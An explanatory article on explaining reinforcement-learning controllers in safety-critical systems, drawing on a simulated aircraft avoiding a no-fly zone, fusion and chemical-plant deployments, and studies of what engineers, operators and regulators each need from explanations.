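# Explaining reinforcement-learning controllers in safety-critical systems: what engineers, operators and regulators each need

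## What does it mean to explain a controller that learned by trial and error?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a form of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Engineers use it to produce controllers, which are programs that read measurements from a physical system and send commands to its valves, heaters or motors. An RL controller follows a rule learned in training, whereas a conventional controller follows one that an engineer wrote. The learned rule is usually a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose individual numbers mean nothing to a human reader.

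In safety-critical control, a failure can injure people or cause serious damage, so people want an account of the rule a controller has learned before they rely on it. Explainable reinforcement learning is the research field that tries to supply one. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers and found no consensus even on how to classify the methods.

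### An aircraft and a no-fly zone

One small example illustrates all the basic terms. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025) describes an agent trained to steer a simulated aircraft around a no-fly zone. The aircraft starts at the top centre of a flat, square airspace, 40 nautical miles on each side, and has to reach a target at the bottom centre. A circular no-fly zone with a radius of 5 nautical miles sits in the middle, blocking the direct route.

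At each step the agent receives the state, which here consists of six numbers: the aircraft's two position coordinates, its distance to the target, its heading, and the two coordinates of the zone's centre. The agent can take one of three actions: turn left 5 degrees, hold the heading or turn right 5 degrees. After each action the simulator returns a new state and a reward, a number that scores the step. An episode ends when the aircraft gets across, enters the zone, touches the edge of the grid or uses up 700 steps.

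| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| A step that brings the aircraft closer to the target | 0 |
| A step that takes it farther away | −2 |
| Touching the edge of the grid | −50 |
| Entering the no-fly zone | −200 |
| Getting across | 200 at the target itself, falling to 5 or less near the corners |

The designers set the trade-offs when they chose these numbers. For instance, a hundred steps spent away from the target add up to the same penalty as one entry into the zone.

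The policy is the learned rule that maps the current state to an action. In this example, it chooses the action with the highest Q-value. A Q-value is the total future reward expected after taking a given action in a given state and following the policy from then on. The network takes in the six numbers, passes them through two layers of 128 units each, and outputs three Q-values, one per action.

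At the start of training the Q-values are worthless, and experience corrects them. Q-learning, the algorithm behind this kind of network, uses the following update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state, a the action, r the reward just received, s′ the next state and a′ any action available there. The discount factor γ makes distant rewards count for less, and the learning rate α sets the size of each correction. The bracket compares the old estimate with a better-informed one, the reward plus the discounted value of the best Q-value in the next state. When the aircraft enters the zone, the −200 first lowers the Q-value of the step that led into it. Later updates carry part of that loss to the step before, and so on back along the route. During training the agent also takes random actions, less often as training goes on, so that it tries routes its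 current estimates rank low.

In the sample flight that Mehmeti and colleagues present, the trained agent follows a smooth curve around the zone and reaches the target after about 315 steps. They call the environment simplified, and it is a toy problem by any operational standard, with one aircraft, one fixed obstacle, no other traffic, and no control over speed or altitude in the experiment. Because the problem is so simple, anyone can see roughly what the aircraft should do and judge whether an explanation of its path makes sense.

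### Why the learned rule is hard to account for

Much of the work on explaining AI began with classifiers, programs that make a single decision about each input, such as labelling a scan "tumour" or "no tumour". Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that methods designed for classifiers fall short for an agent that makes a series of linked decisions. They write that such a method may identify the inputs that influenced one action without clarifying how the action serves the long-term objective or how the agent will handle what follows.

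Suppose the aircraft starts out pointing straight at the target. Holding course and turning 5 degrees both bring it closer, so both earn a reward of 0, and the immediate reward can't explain why the controller turns. The reward of −200 comes only if the aircraft holds its course for 14 miles. Hardly any single step causes that outcome, because until very late the aircraft could still avoid the zone by turning at the next step.

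The rewards also conflict. A wide detour lowers the chance of entering the zone but can lose 2 points a step and may end far from the target. The Q-value combines all of this into one number. Suppose, for illustration, that at the last point where a turn can still clear the zone, the network outputs 150 for left, 149 for right and −190 for holding course. The zone explains why the controller prefers left to straight on, but there is almost no good explanation for why it prefers left to right. The two routes mirror each other, and the one-point gap may be an accident of training.

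The agent's actions also affect its own future inputs, whereas a classifier's label for one scan does not change the next scan. Once the aircraft's first turns commit it to one side of the zone, it never encounters the states on the other side during that flight. The agent's actions also determine its training data, because it collects that data by flying. Its Q-values for places it seldom visited are therefore based on little experience, which can't be seen from the three numbers it outputs.

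Conventional controllers, like learned ones, have delayed effects and shape their own inputs, but somebody wrote their rule down. The DIII-D tokamak in San Diego, a research machine that holds hot plasma in a magnetic field for fusion experiments, has run both kinds. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga, Butt and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that guards against tearing modes, a type of plasma instability. A machine-learning model estimates the probability of a tearing mode, and a written rule acts on the estimate. Above 10%, one of the machine's microwave sources changes its aim to suppress the instability; above 20%, a second does the same. Another DIII-D controller adjusts beam power with one line of arithmetic, a gain multiplied by the difference between a plasma wave's target strength and its detected strength.

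An engineer can explain why the microwave beam moved by citing the 10% threshold. The threshold explains the step from the estimated probability to the action, but not how the learned model produced that estimate. The aircraft's policy has no comparable rule to cite. A network of its size has 17,795 adjustable numbers, and any one turn depends on thousands of them at once.

### Kinds of explanation

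"Explain the controller" can therefore mean several things. A local explanation accounts for one decision, such as a left turn at a certain spot. A global explanation accounts for the policy's behavior across many situations, such as whether the aircraft always passes on the same side or how close it usually comes to the zone. Saulières adds an intermediate target, a particular sequence of steps, which in the example would be one whole flight. Explaining a single turn correctly gives little assurance about flights that begin elsewhere, while a good overall description may leave one odd turn unexplained.

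Methods also differ in when they make a controller readable. Many leave the trained network as it is and produce an explanation afterwards, which the literature calls post hoc. The alternative is a policy that is readable by design, such as a short decision tree that turns the aircraft whenever the zone lies ahead within a set distance. The tree is itself the explanation, because it is what steers the aircraft. A post hoc explanation always raises the question of faithfulness, meaning how closely it matches what actually produced the behaviour.

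A surrogate is a simple model, often a decision tree, that researchers train to imitate the network. It is easy to mistake for a policy that is readable by design, but the network still flies the aircraft, and the two can disagree. Saulières lists 54 works on policies that are readable by design and 34 on surrogates. The first figure somewhat overstates the work on explanation, because it includes layered policies that their designers built for performance. A tree with thousands of branches is also too large to read in practice.

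Explanation methods also differ in their starting point. A technical method reports quantities in the model or policy, such as the influence of each of the six inputs on the highest Q-value, and is usually tested for accuracy. A human-centred method starts from the recipient's question and task, and is judged by what the recipient can do after receiving the explanation. For example, an air traffic controller who asks "why not right?" may need to decide within seconds whether to accept the suggested turn, and the explanation succeeds if it improves that decision.

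Technical and human-centred studies can use the same algorithm, such as a program that searches for the smallest change of heading that would flip the output from left to right. In a technical study, researchers check that the flip really occurs, while in a human-centred one they first find out what the air traffic controller wants to compare and later measure whether the answer helped.

The main families of methods that Saulières and Baier and colleagues describe look like this when applied to the aircraft:

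| Family | What the recipient gets |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A score for how much each of the six inputs contributed to the output |
| Reward decomposition | The Q-value split into its sources, such as the zone penalty and the reward for arrival |
| Counterfactual explanation | What would have happened, or been chosen, had the heading, position or action been different |
| Causal model | A chain of effects that links a turn to its later results |
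| Policy summary | A small selection of flights or moments that conveys how the policy behaves |
| Surrogate model | A simpler rule that imitates the network |
| Readable policy | A tree, rule list, equation or short program that steers the aircraft itself |
| Visual analysis | Plots of the network's internal values or behaviour for a specialist to explore |

### Where RL control stands in 2026

The aircraft exists only in simulation, where a wrong turn does no harm. RL controllers have also operated outside simulation, and the conditions under which they did so affect what there is to explain.

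In September 2026, the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory announced PACMAN, a software framework that runs many machine-learning models and controllers together on the DIII-D fusion device, according to Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026). Most of these models and controllers do not use RL. Rothstein and colleagues describe five experiments in detail. One used an RL controller, and another used the tearing-mode controller with the 10% and 20% thresholds. The researchers also mention two other RL controllers that have run in the framework.

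The RL controller in the experiment adjusted the power of the tokamak's particle beams and microwave heating to track a target plasma pressure and create internal barriers that hold heat in the core. Researchers trained it on a plasma simulator, then ran it on the tokamak, where it issued a new command every 50 milliseconds. Even a very focused human operator needs seconds to respond, according to Rothstein in *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (gHale, 2026). Nobody can read an explanation before the command takes effect, so any explanation for a person has to come before or after the experiment.

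PACMAN surrounds its learned part with written safeguards. It holds every command between a fixed minimum and maximum. If an essential measurement fails, the affected controller issues no command, and if two controllers issue conflicting commands, the software sends neither and alerts the operators. If the heating did not change at a certain moment, the cause may therefore be a limit or a faulty sensor, which an explanation of the neural network alone would miss.

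At least one chemical plant also uses an RL controller routinely. ENEOS Materials in Yokkaichi, Japan, runs a distillation column with a controller it developed with Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control systems. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored, the team first trained the controller on a simulator it had built from plant data. Engineers then compared the controller's actions with what they knew of the process. If they could not easily explain its behaviour, or if its energy benefit was unclear, they trained it again.

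That is an explanation requirement with real consequences, although the article mentions no dedicated explanation method. The test seems to have been whether people who knew the column could make sense of what the controller did. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted, which was feasible for a job with a 15-minute cycle. The controller took direct control only after that, within rule-based limits and with the plant's existing alarms and automatic shutdowns still active. Operators can switch it off at any time.

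In early 2022 the controller ran for 35 days without a manual takeover. Yokogawa (2023) announced the controller's official adoption after almost a year of field testing, and by 2026 it had been in operation for more than four years. ENEOS reports that it uses about 40% less steam than manual control. These figures come from the plant's owner and its supplier, and they cover a single column.

The technology is now spreading beyond that column. On 19 November 2026 Yokogawa began selling a version of CENTUM, its plant-wide control system, that includes AI functions as standard and supports "AI control", according to its release *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). The release's headline does not name the learning method. *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a Le Fil IA news summary that AI agents wrote and no person read before publication,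 identifies it as the RL algorithm that runs at Yokkaichi. It adds that operators monitor the function from their usual workstation, much as they would a conventional control loop. If so, operators who never spent six months checking a controller's recommendations could find a learned policy on the same screen as their ordinary loops.

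## Who asks for explanations, and what are they trying to decide?

At Yokkaichi, the engineers had to decide whether to retrain the controller, and the operators had to decide whether to enter its recommendation. A safety authority would want to know whether the controller could ever push the distillation column outside its limits.

Researchers and standards bodies have published several classifications of the people who ask for explanations, usually calling them "stakeholders". These classifications differ in whom they include.

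### The published maps

In *Interpretability requirements*, the University of York's guidance on assuring autonomous systems, Ward asks what needs explaining, when and for whom. Ward expects developers to want mainly global explanations, which help them predict where a model will go wrong, plus some local ones for unusual cases. End users and accident investigators mostly need local explanations. Needs also depend on the project's purpose. A team that must account for accidents afterwards, for legal reasons, needs something different from a team that cannot tolerate an accident and so has to predict the system's behaviour in advance.

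Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, write about RL specifically and divide the work into four phases, which a team may repeat:

- **Development.** RL experts define the state, actions and reward, and need explanations that let them compare versions of a model.
- **Learning.** Domain experts, who know the task rather than the algorithm, give the agent feedback or advice. They need to see what it has learned so far in terms they understand.
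- **Evaluation.** Domain and RL experts decide whether the agent is ready, needs more training or needs a new problem definition. A summary of its behaviour helps here.
- **Deployment.** End users work with the agent and need short explanations that do not distract them.

The overview of the phases doesn't include regulators, although the developer of a safety-critical controller often can't decide alone to put it into service.

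In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) sort people by their relation to the system. Creators build or own it. Operators give it inputs and receive its outputs, and executors make decisions informed by those outputs. Decision-subjects are affected by those decisions, data-subjects supplied personal data for training, and examiners audit or investigate the system. One person can hold several roles. During the six-month trial at Yokkaichi, for example, whoever sat at the panel was both operator and executor.

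Once the controller took over the valves, nobody made the executor's decision any more, and the operator could only choose whether to leave the controller on. Tomsett and colleagues took most of their examples from settings where a person acts on the output, such as loans, medical treatment and bail, and their scheme fits less well when the output goes straight to a valve.

The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, identifies who needs explanations in its standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. It published the final version as IEEE 7001-2021, according to IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which names five groups: end users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its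 own transparency scale from 0 to 5, with a testable requirement at each level.

For the end users of a robot, level 1 is a manual and level 2 is an interactive visualisation or simulation. Level 3 is a function that answers "why did you just do that?", and level 4 is one that answers "what would you do if...?" The draft left level 5 undefined, but *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) lists it as continuous explanation based on the user's needs and context. Certifiers start with documents showing how the manufacturer tested the system. At higher levels they may also need the source code and the materials needed to repeat the tests.

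Engineers appear in this standard only as the people who must supply transparency, so it has no scale for their own needs. Operators are hard to place, because someone like an air traffic controller is an expert in traffic but may know nothing about neural networks. Winfield and colleagues list operators beside designers, as people who apply the standard, and describe end users as non-experts, with a care robot as the main example.

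### What each decision demands

*Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2022) compares two audiences for explanations of the same RL controller. The controller docks a vessel in a simulation of Trondheim harbour, using nine inputs to set five thruster commands. Its developer works in simulation, with no time pressure or personal risk, and looks for edge cases. A seafarer supervising the vessel has other displays to watch, wants to avoid edge cases and must step in if one occurs.

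Gjærum and colleagues therefore designed two displays of the same feature attributions. The developer gets plots of every input's score over time, next to the vessel's states and commands. The seafarer sees the thruster forces drawn on the vessel, with the scores merged into four, for distance to the berth, velocity, obstacle and heading. Merging makes the display faster to read, but the single velocity score no longer shows whether forward, sideways or turning motion mattered, which a developer tracing a fault would need to know.

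*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* is a case study based on Project Bluebird, a British research programme on AI for air traffic control. It describes a hypothetical trial in which an RL agent recommends turns and altitude changes to the controller supervising a sector of the London Area Control Centre. The controller needs to know quickly why the agent recommends a particular instruction for a particular aircraft at that moment. A developer investigating an odd recommendation needs internal details, such as which parts of the reward dominated and where the policy was uncertain. The regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, needs structured evidence that links the agent's behaviour to established competency standards. According to the case study, these needs may require entirely different methods.

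The table below combines these accounts with the Yokkaichi case. Accident investigators have a separate column because they start from an event that has already happened.

| | Engineer | Operator | Approving regulator | Accident investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Release the controller, retrain it or change its design | Accept an action, override it or switch the controller off | Allow a stated use, refuse it or set conditions | Establish what caused the event |
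| Time | Usually no immediate pressure | Seconds in air traffic; about 15 minutes in the Yokkaichi trial | The length of a formal review | After the event |
| Knowledge to assume | Data analysis and RL; sometimes little about the plant | The plant or traffic; often little about RL | Safety standards and evidence; RL knowledge varies | Reconstructing events; RL knowledge varies |
| Object | The whole policy, plus its failures | One decision, plus a sense of when to distrust the controller | The whole policy under the approved conditions, plus how the developer built and tested it | One sequence of decisions |
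| Harm from a wrong explanation | A fault goes into service | A bad action goes through, or a good one does not | An unsafe system enters service, or a safe one stays out | The real cause remains |

The last row is inferred, not measured, but the example of the aircraft and the no-fly zone shows how it could happen. At the last point where a turn could clear the zone, the left and right turns had almost equal Q-values. An explanation that read "left, to avoid the zone" would leave out that turning right would do nearly as well.

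In a real sector, an air traffic controller with other traffic on the left might take the sentence to mean that passing on the right is dangerous, and so reject the better option. An engineer could miss that the policy barely distinguishes the two sides, so a small change in the inputs might reverse its choice. A regulator who read a hundred such sentences might conclude that the aircraft reliably passes on the left, and approve procedures that depend on that. Winfield and colleagues also cite evidence that explanations can make people over-confident in a model.

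### Where the three-way division breaks down

Interviews at REHAU, a German plastics manufacturer, show that such a table is useful but limited. Heider, Stegherr and colleagues asked staff about a planned assistant that would recommend machine settings (*Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems*, 2022). The assistant would learn if-then rules from labelled examples rather than by RL. After a pilot interview with a director, the researchers interviewed four people about five roles: operator, team leader, production manager, process engineer and data scientist.

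The answers differed by role. Operators should get two or three sentences of text on request, without graphs or formulae. The total number of rules hardly mattered for them as long as no more than about four applied at once. A process engineer would study the whole model, which could have at most 15 to 20 rules for the task under discussion. Data scientists could work with formulae and cared most about statistical testing.

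Two of the four interviewees had held more than one role. The process engineer had started as an operator and then led a team, and another interviewee had risen from operator to plant management. None of the four was working as an operator at the time, so the study's account of operators comes from former operators and data specialists.

The interviewees also expected the need for explanation to depend on experience, regardless of job title. They expected novices to want more explanation than average, but thought veterans might too, because veterans would need convincing when the system found something they had missed. The director expected that as the assistant did more by itself, operators would ask for less explanation and process engineers would ask for more.

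In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) criticise schemes that infer people's needs from their role or from their position on a scale from novice to expert. These include the scheme of Tomsett and colleagues and the division into model builders, breakers and consumers that Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) proposed in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*. An auditor, for instance, might want the same detailed view of individual inputs as the model's builder but lack the builder's training.

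Suresh and colleagues describe people's knowledge separately from their needs. Knowledge can be formal (theory), instrumental (skill with tools) or personal (experience), and each kind can concern machine learning, the subject matter or the wider setting. Needs range from long-term goals through shorter-term objectives to immediate tasks. An operator at Yokkaichi may have deep personal knowledge of the column but no formal knowledge of machine learning. The operator's immediate task is to check one recommendation.

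The researchers applied this framework to 58 papers and found that it could describe the people and needs in all of them. This tests the framework's coverage, not whether it leads to better explanations. The objection still weakens the table's knowledge row, which is best treated as a starting assumption to check with the people who will receive the explanations.

Operators also want different things from explanations, depending on how much time they have. In *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, Valle, Lema and colleagues tried out two RL prototypes with Spanish air traffic staff. Flow managers, who plan traffic a day ahead, valued being able to trace a solution down to individual flights, whereas controllers separating aircraft in real time wanted little more than the conflict and the best way to resolve it. The flow managers also said that some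 details they would never consult in operation would probably be useful in certification and training.

The word "regulator" also covers two jobs. Tomsett and colleagues group safety testers, auditors and forensic investigators together as examiners, but note that testers look at possible future outputs and investigators at past ones. An authority that is unsure about an application can ask the manufacturer for another test, but an investigator can't rerun the accident and depends on what the system recorded. This is why Winfield and colleagues give investigators a separate scale that begins with a recording device. Mehmeti and colleagues mention that the European aviation regulator also treats explanation after operation as a separate category.

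Investigating an RL controller can be especially difficult. Tomsett and colleagues argue that an explanation produced after the event should be identical to the one the system would have given at the time, and that any "what if?" test should run on the system as it was then. They expect this to be very resource-intensive when an RL model keeps updating itself. The Bluebird scenario avoids this problem by freezing the policy during the trial, although investigators would still need the exact version of the policy and the inputs it received.

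"Engineer", "operator" and "regulator" therefore work better as names for decisions than for people. The Yokkaichi operators who checked recommendations were doing an operator's job, but they were also helping to determine whether the controller was ready, which Retzlaff and colleagues would call evaluation.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have put the same RL controller before engineers, operators and regulators and compared what they needed. Gjærum and colleagues cover a developer and a seafarer but no regulator. The Bluebird case study covers all three, but its trial is hypothetical and the needs it lists come from analysis rather than from participants. Heider and colleagues asked people about one system from several points of view, but they included no regulator and the system did not use RL. Arana-Catania, Sonee and colleagues (2025) review the literature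 in *Explainable reinforcement and causal learning for improving trust to 6G stakeholders* and match explanation methods to network providers, legal authorities and end users of future mobile networks. They call most explainable-AI research "stakeholder-agnostic", meaning that it is not aimed at a particular recipient.

Other studies each cover a single group. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) reports interviews with 10 RL practitioners. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) worked only with air traffic controllers for *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*.

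Comparing the three groups therefore means combining separate studies, which looked at different systems and used different methods. The practitioners worked in fields such as wind farms, game design and recommender systems, and answered questions about explanation tools they already used. The air traffic controllers thought aloud while watching two agents handle simulated traffic, and neither agent used RL. If the practitioners and the controllers ask for different things, the cause could be the decisions they face, the systems they were considering or how the researchers gathered their views.

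## How do researchers find out what each group needs?

Some studies find out what people need to know, and others test whether a given explanation supplies it. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of empirical studies, places the first kind at the start of a project, when designers identify the goal, and the second at the end, when they have built an interface and evaluate it with people. Interviews can uncover what people want explained, but only testing can show whether the explanation helps them. For example, an operator who asks for a reason behind every valve movement may handle plant upsets no better after getting one.

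### Asking people

In a semi-structured interview, the researcher brings a list of topics but also follows up on whatever the participant raises. To analyze the transcripts thematically, researchers split them into statements, give each statement a short label called a code, group the codes into themes, and check the themes against the transcripts. Researchers can learn people's reasons and the words they use from interviews, but they miss what people do without thinking, have forgotten, or have never encountered.

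In *Questioning the AI* (2020), Liao, Gruen and Miller interviewed 20 designers of AI products at IBM for 45 to 60 minutes each. One designer, who worked on a supply-chain tool, said users wanted to know the reason for a predicted delay because it determined what they did next. They could do nothing about the weather, but a phone call might fix a smaller problem. Interviews are good at showing how users would act on an explanation. However, the designers were speaking for their users, so their accounts of users' needs were second-hand, and the products were mostly analytics and decision-support tools.

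Liao and colleagues also built a question bank, a list of things users might ask about an AI system. They started with the explanation methods that existing algorithms support and worked out which question each could answer. The bank has nine categories: input, output, performance, how, why, why not, what if, "how to be that" and "how to still be this". For the aircraft and the no-fly zone, a "how to be that" question would be "What must change for the agent to turn right instead of left?" A "how to still be this" question would be "How far could the heading drift with the agent still choosing left?"

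Each designer first listed users' questions without help and then went through the question bank on cards. The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 46 fell outside the bank's categories. The researchers set aside 22 of those as too specific to one product and drew five new forms of question from the other 24. The bank was likely to have gaps from the start, because it had no cards for questions that no algorithm could answer.

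In *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) found more gaps in the question bank by comparing it with what 12 art historians said while using an AI image-search tool. They added 11 questions to the existing 49. Some were basic, such as what a button does. Others were about who is responsible for the system, how updates have changed it, and whether it learns from the user's actions. An operator whose supplier retrains an RL controller could well ask all three.

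The researchers also struggled to tell some of the original questions apart, such as how the system makes predictions and what its overall logic is. A question bank works well as an interviewer's checklist but is less reliable for counting needs, because two people may file the same remark under different questions.

*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021) adds two follow-up questions: why would you ask this, and what would a good answer look like? Its researchers found these useful with nine doctors and research nurses. An air traffic controller who asks "why left?" may want to know whether a right turn would have been safe.

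### Starting from the work

Task analysis examines a person's job before considering what explanations they need. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) describes one version, goal-directed task analysis, for people who supervise groups of robots. The analyst lists the overall goal, the sub-goals, the decisions each sub-goal involves and the information each decision requires. The analyst then sorts that information into the three levels of situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on), which are perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean and predicting what will happen next.

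Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)*, use the three levels of situation awareness to decide what an AI system should explain. At the first level, an air traffic controller who must accept or refuse the agent's left turn would need the aircraft's position, its heading and the suggested turn. At the second, the controller would need to know that the agent is avoiding the zone and that a right turn would do nearly as well. At the third, the controller would need to know where the aircraft will pass and what the agent will do if the controller refuses.

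Task analysis can reveal needs that nobody thought to mention, but it depends on the analyst's account of the job, which may be simpler than the job itself. Talking to the people who do the work can reduce that risk. Hill, Kovesdi and colleagues (2025) combined interviews with task analysis for *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System*, which covers the control rooms of Fermilab, a US particle physics laboratory. They interviewed control-room operators first and equipment experts, engineers and physicists second. They argue that designing for everyone equally from the outset adds complexity and makes a display harder to use. The guide concerns control displays in general, but the same risk applies to an explanation meant for everybody.

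Scenario-based design describes how people would use a future tool before anyone builds it. For *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) held two sessions with operators at TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and much of Germany. They wrote problem scenarios from what they learned, specified step by step what the operator and the software would do in each, and sketched an interface. Their tool is an optimiser and does not use RL. The scenarios separate a real-time emergency from planning a day ahead, a difference that could easily go unmentioned if researchers asked only a general question such as "what would you like explained?" The scenarios describe imagined behaviour, and real operators may act differently.

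In participatory design, future users help to make the design decisions. Two Coast Guard members co-wrote *Explainable AI Solutions for the U.S. Coast Guard Command Center* (Haque, Lapadula and colleagues, 2024), which describes a project at a command centre. Such partners can reject an unworkable idea early. After months on a project, though, they know the system better than colleagues who will be seeing it for the first time.

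In a think-aloud session, participants say what is going through their minds as they work, so researchers hear questions as they arise. The method misses whatever people do silently, and talking can interfere with an urgent task. Think-aloud sessions can also show what an explanation changes. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026) recorded safety drivers' thoughts before and after the drivers considered the explanations on a dashboard display (*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*). The car's planner had learned by inverse RL, which infers a reward from examples of human driving.

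On a private track, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The display indicated that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle, although there was none. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place, so the driver's first explanation was wrong.

### From nine people to a questionnaire

Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, studied what people infer when they watch an RL agent learn, starting with a small exploratory study and following it with a larger one. In the first, nine people, five of them students with some exposure to RL, watched recordings of an agent learning to cross a grid of ice without falling into a hole. They imagined themselves as its teacher and thought aloud, in interviews of about 45 minutes.

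The researchers isolated 264 statements, merged those with the same meaning and identified four themes: the agent's goals (23 mentions), its knowledge (36), its decision-making (50) and its learning mechanisms (18). They put rarer topics, such as perception and feelings, in a leftover category. One researcher did the main coding, and senior colleagues spent 30 hours reviewing it. Then 26 people checked the themes in a workshop.

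The set-up influenced what participants said. Those who saw the recordings as short clips made about three times as many statements as those who saw them whole. One of the prompts asked what was going on in the agent's "brain", and participants described memory and deliberation. Hilpert and colleagues acknowledge that this wording and the human-like figure on the screen may have encouraged such descriptions. They also report that at least one participant inferred that the agent wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward did not include safety. Someone supervising a real controller could make the same mistake.

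The one later study used an online questionnaire with 34 people. It replaced the figure with a cleaning robot and a robot arm that pushes a box of medication, and it added a second RL algorithm. Participants watched six videos. After each, they rated the relevance of every theme from 1 to 7 and answered an open question about it. Average relevance was above the neutral score of 4 at all three stages of learning. The researchers also divided each theme into four sub-groups.

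Hilpert and colleagues call this study confirmatory. The ratings support the relevance of the four themes, and the answers add detail, but they cannot show that people would raise the themes unprompted or that there is no fifth. The researchers analysed 816 responses, exactly one per theme for each of 34 people and six videos. Every response therefore answered a question that had already named its theme, and a person who is asked what goals a robot has will usually name one. Neither study gave participants an explanation to test, so it remains unknown whether addressing these themes would help anyone supervise a controller.

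### What a small sample can rule out

Suppose a share p of a population has some need, and everyone who has it would mention it in an interview. The chance that one randomly chosen person does not mention it is 1 − p, and the chance that none of n people does is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest share that is still compatible with silence at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

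With 10 people, 0.05^(1/10) is 0.741, so p is about 26%. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* interviewed 10 people, so about a quarter of the population could still have a need that none of them mentioned. With 14 people, 0.05^(1/14) is 0.807 and p is about 19%. For the four people interviewed at REHAU, the limit would be about 53%. Getting it below 5% takes 59 people.

The same arithmetic shows why small interview studies are good at finding kinds of need. If 30% of a population has a need, the chance that at least one of 10 interviewees mentions it is 97%. But these studies are poor at measuring how common a need is. If three of 10 interviewees mention a need, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the population that has it runs from about 7% to 65%.

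Even these bounds are optimistic, because they assume random sampling. Most researchers interview whoever they can reach, which statisticians call a convenience sample. Liao and colleagues, for example, recruited through IBM's internal chat groups. Ten operators from one plant may have had the same training and manager, so the tenth interview adds less than it would in a random sample. Operators who distrust the controller may not volunteer, in which case interviewing more volunteers won't reveal what those operators need.

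People also don't mention every need they have. If only half of those with a need would think to mention it, the 26% limit applies only to that half, and up to 52% could have the need.

### Testing whether an explanation helps

A controlled experiment randomly assigns people to groups that differ only in the explanation they receive, but keeping everything else the same is difficult. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) had 47 people handle faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant, with or without a support system that used RL. They collected questionnaires, eye-tracking data, smartwatch readings and simulator logs. The supported group received recommendations and procedures as well as reasons, so a difference between the groups can't be attributed to the explanations alone.

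Researchers also have to choose what to measure. The common options record different things:

| Measure | What the researcher does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Shows a situation and an explanation, then asks what the controller will do next | People can guess, or predict well from a wrong idea of the rule |
| Task performance | Scores the job itself, such as how quickly a team clears a fault | People may do well without using the explanation |
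| Appropriate reliance | Mixes good and bad recommendations and counts how often people accept the good and reject the bad | Someone must know which recommendations are bad |
| Workload | Asks how demanding the task was, or uses signs such as response time | Less effort may mean less checking |
| Rated satisfaction or trust | Asks people to agree or disagree with statements, often on a five-point scale | Records an opinion, which may not match what people can do |

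Researchers can also measure situation awareness. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) describes the usual technique, in which researchers stop a simulation at a random point, blank the display and ask the participant factual questions. The answers show what the participant knew at that moment.

A hypothetical example shows the difference between reliance and trust, which are easy to confuse. An operator receives 80 good recommendations and 20 bad ones. Without explanations, the operator accepts 70 of the good and 5 of the bad, making 85 correct decisions. With explanations, the operator accepts 78 of the good and 15 of the bad. Correct decisions fall to 83 and accepted bad recommendations triple, even though the rise in total acceptance from 75 to 93 looks like success.

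In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review earlier work and find mixed evidence on how explanations affect people's reliance on AI. In several studies, explanations made people rely more on an AI whether or not it was right, while in others they reduced over-reliance.

### The case for objective measures

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that the field has relied on the wrong evidence. Most researchers score their explanations by computer, and those who involve people commonly ask for opinions. Such ratings can vary with the wording of a question and with who answers it, and they don't show whether the explanation served its purpose. They want researchers to measure "actionability", which they define as an explanation's ability to affect or change human behaviour.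 To do this, researchers must first decide who the explanation is for and what that person should be able to do with it.

For someone debugging an agent, they propose four main tests:

- **Next action.** Predict what the agent will do next, which is forward simulation.
- **Goal.** Pick out the goal that the agent's reward encouraged.
- **Sub-goal.** Say what the agent is trying to achieve over the next few steps.
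- **Counterfactual.** Identify a change in the situation that would alter the agent's action.

For people who work alongside an agent, they suggest scoring the joint task and counting how often team members get in each other's way. Time taken can supplement any of these measures, but it is noisy.
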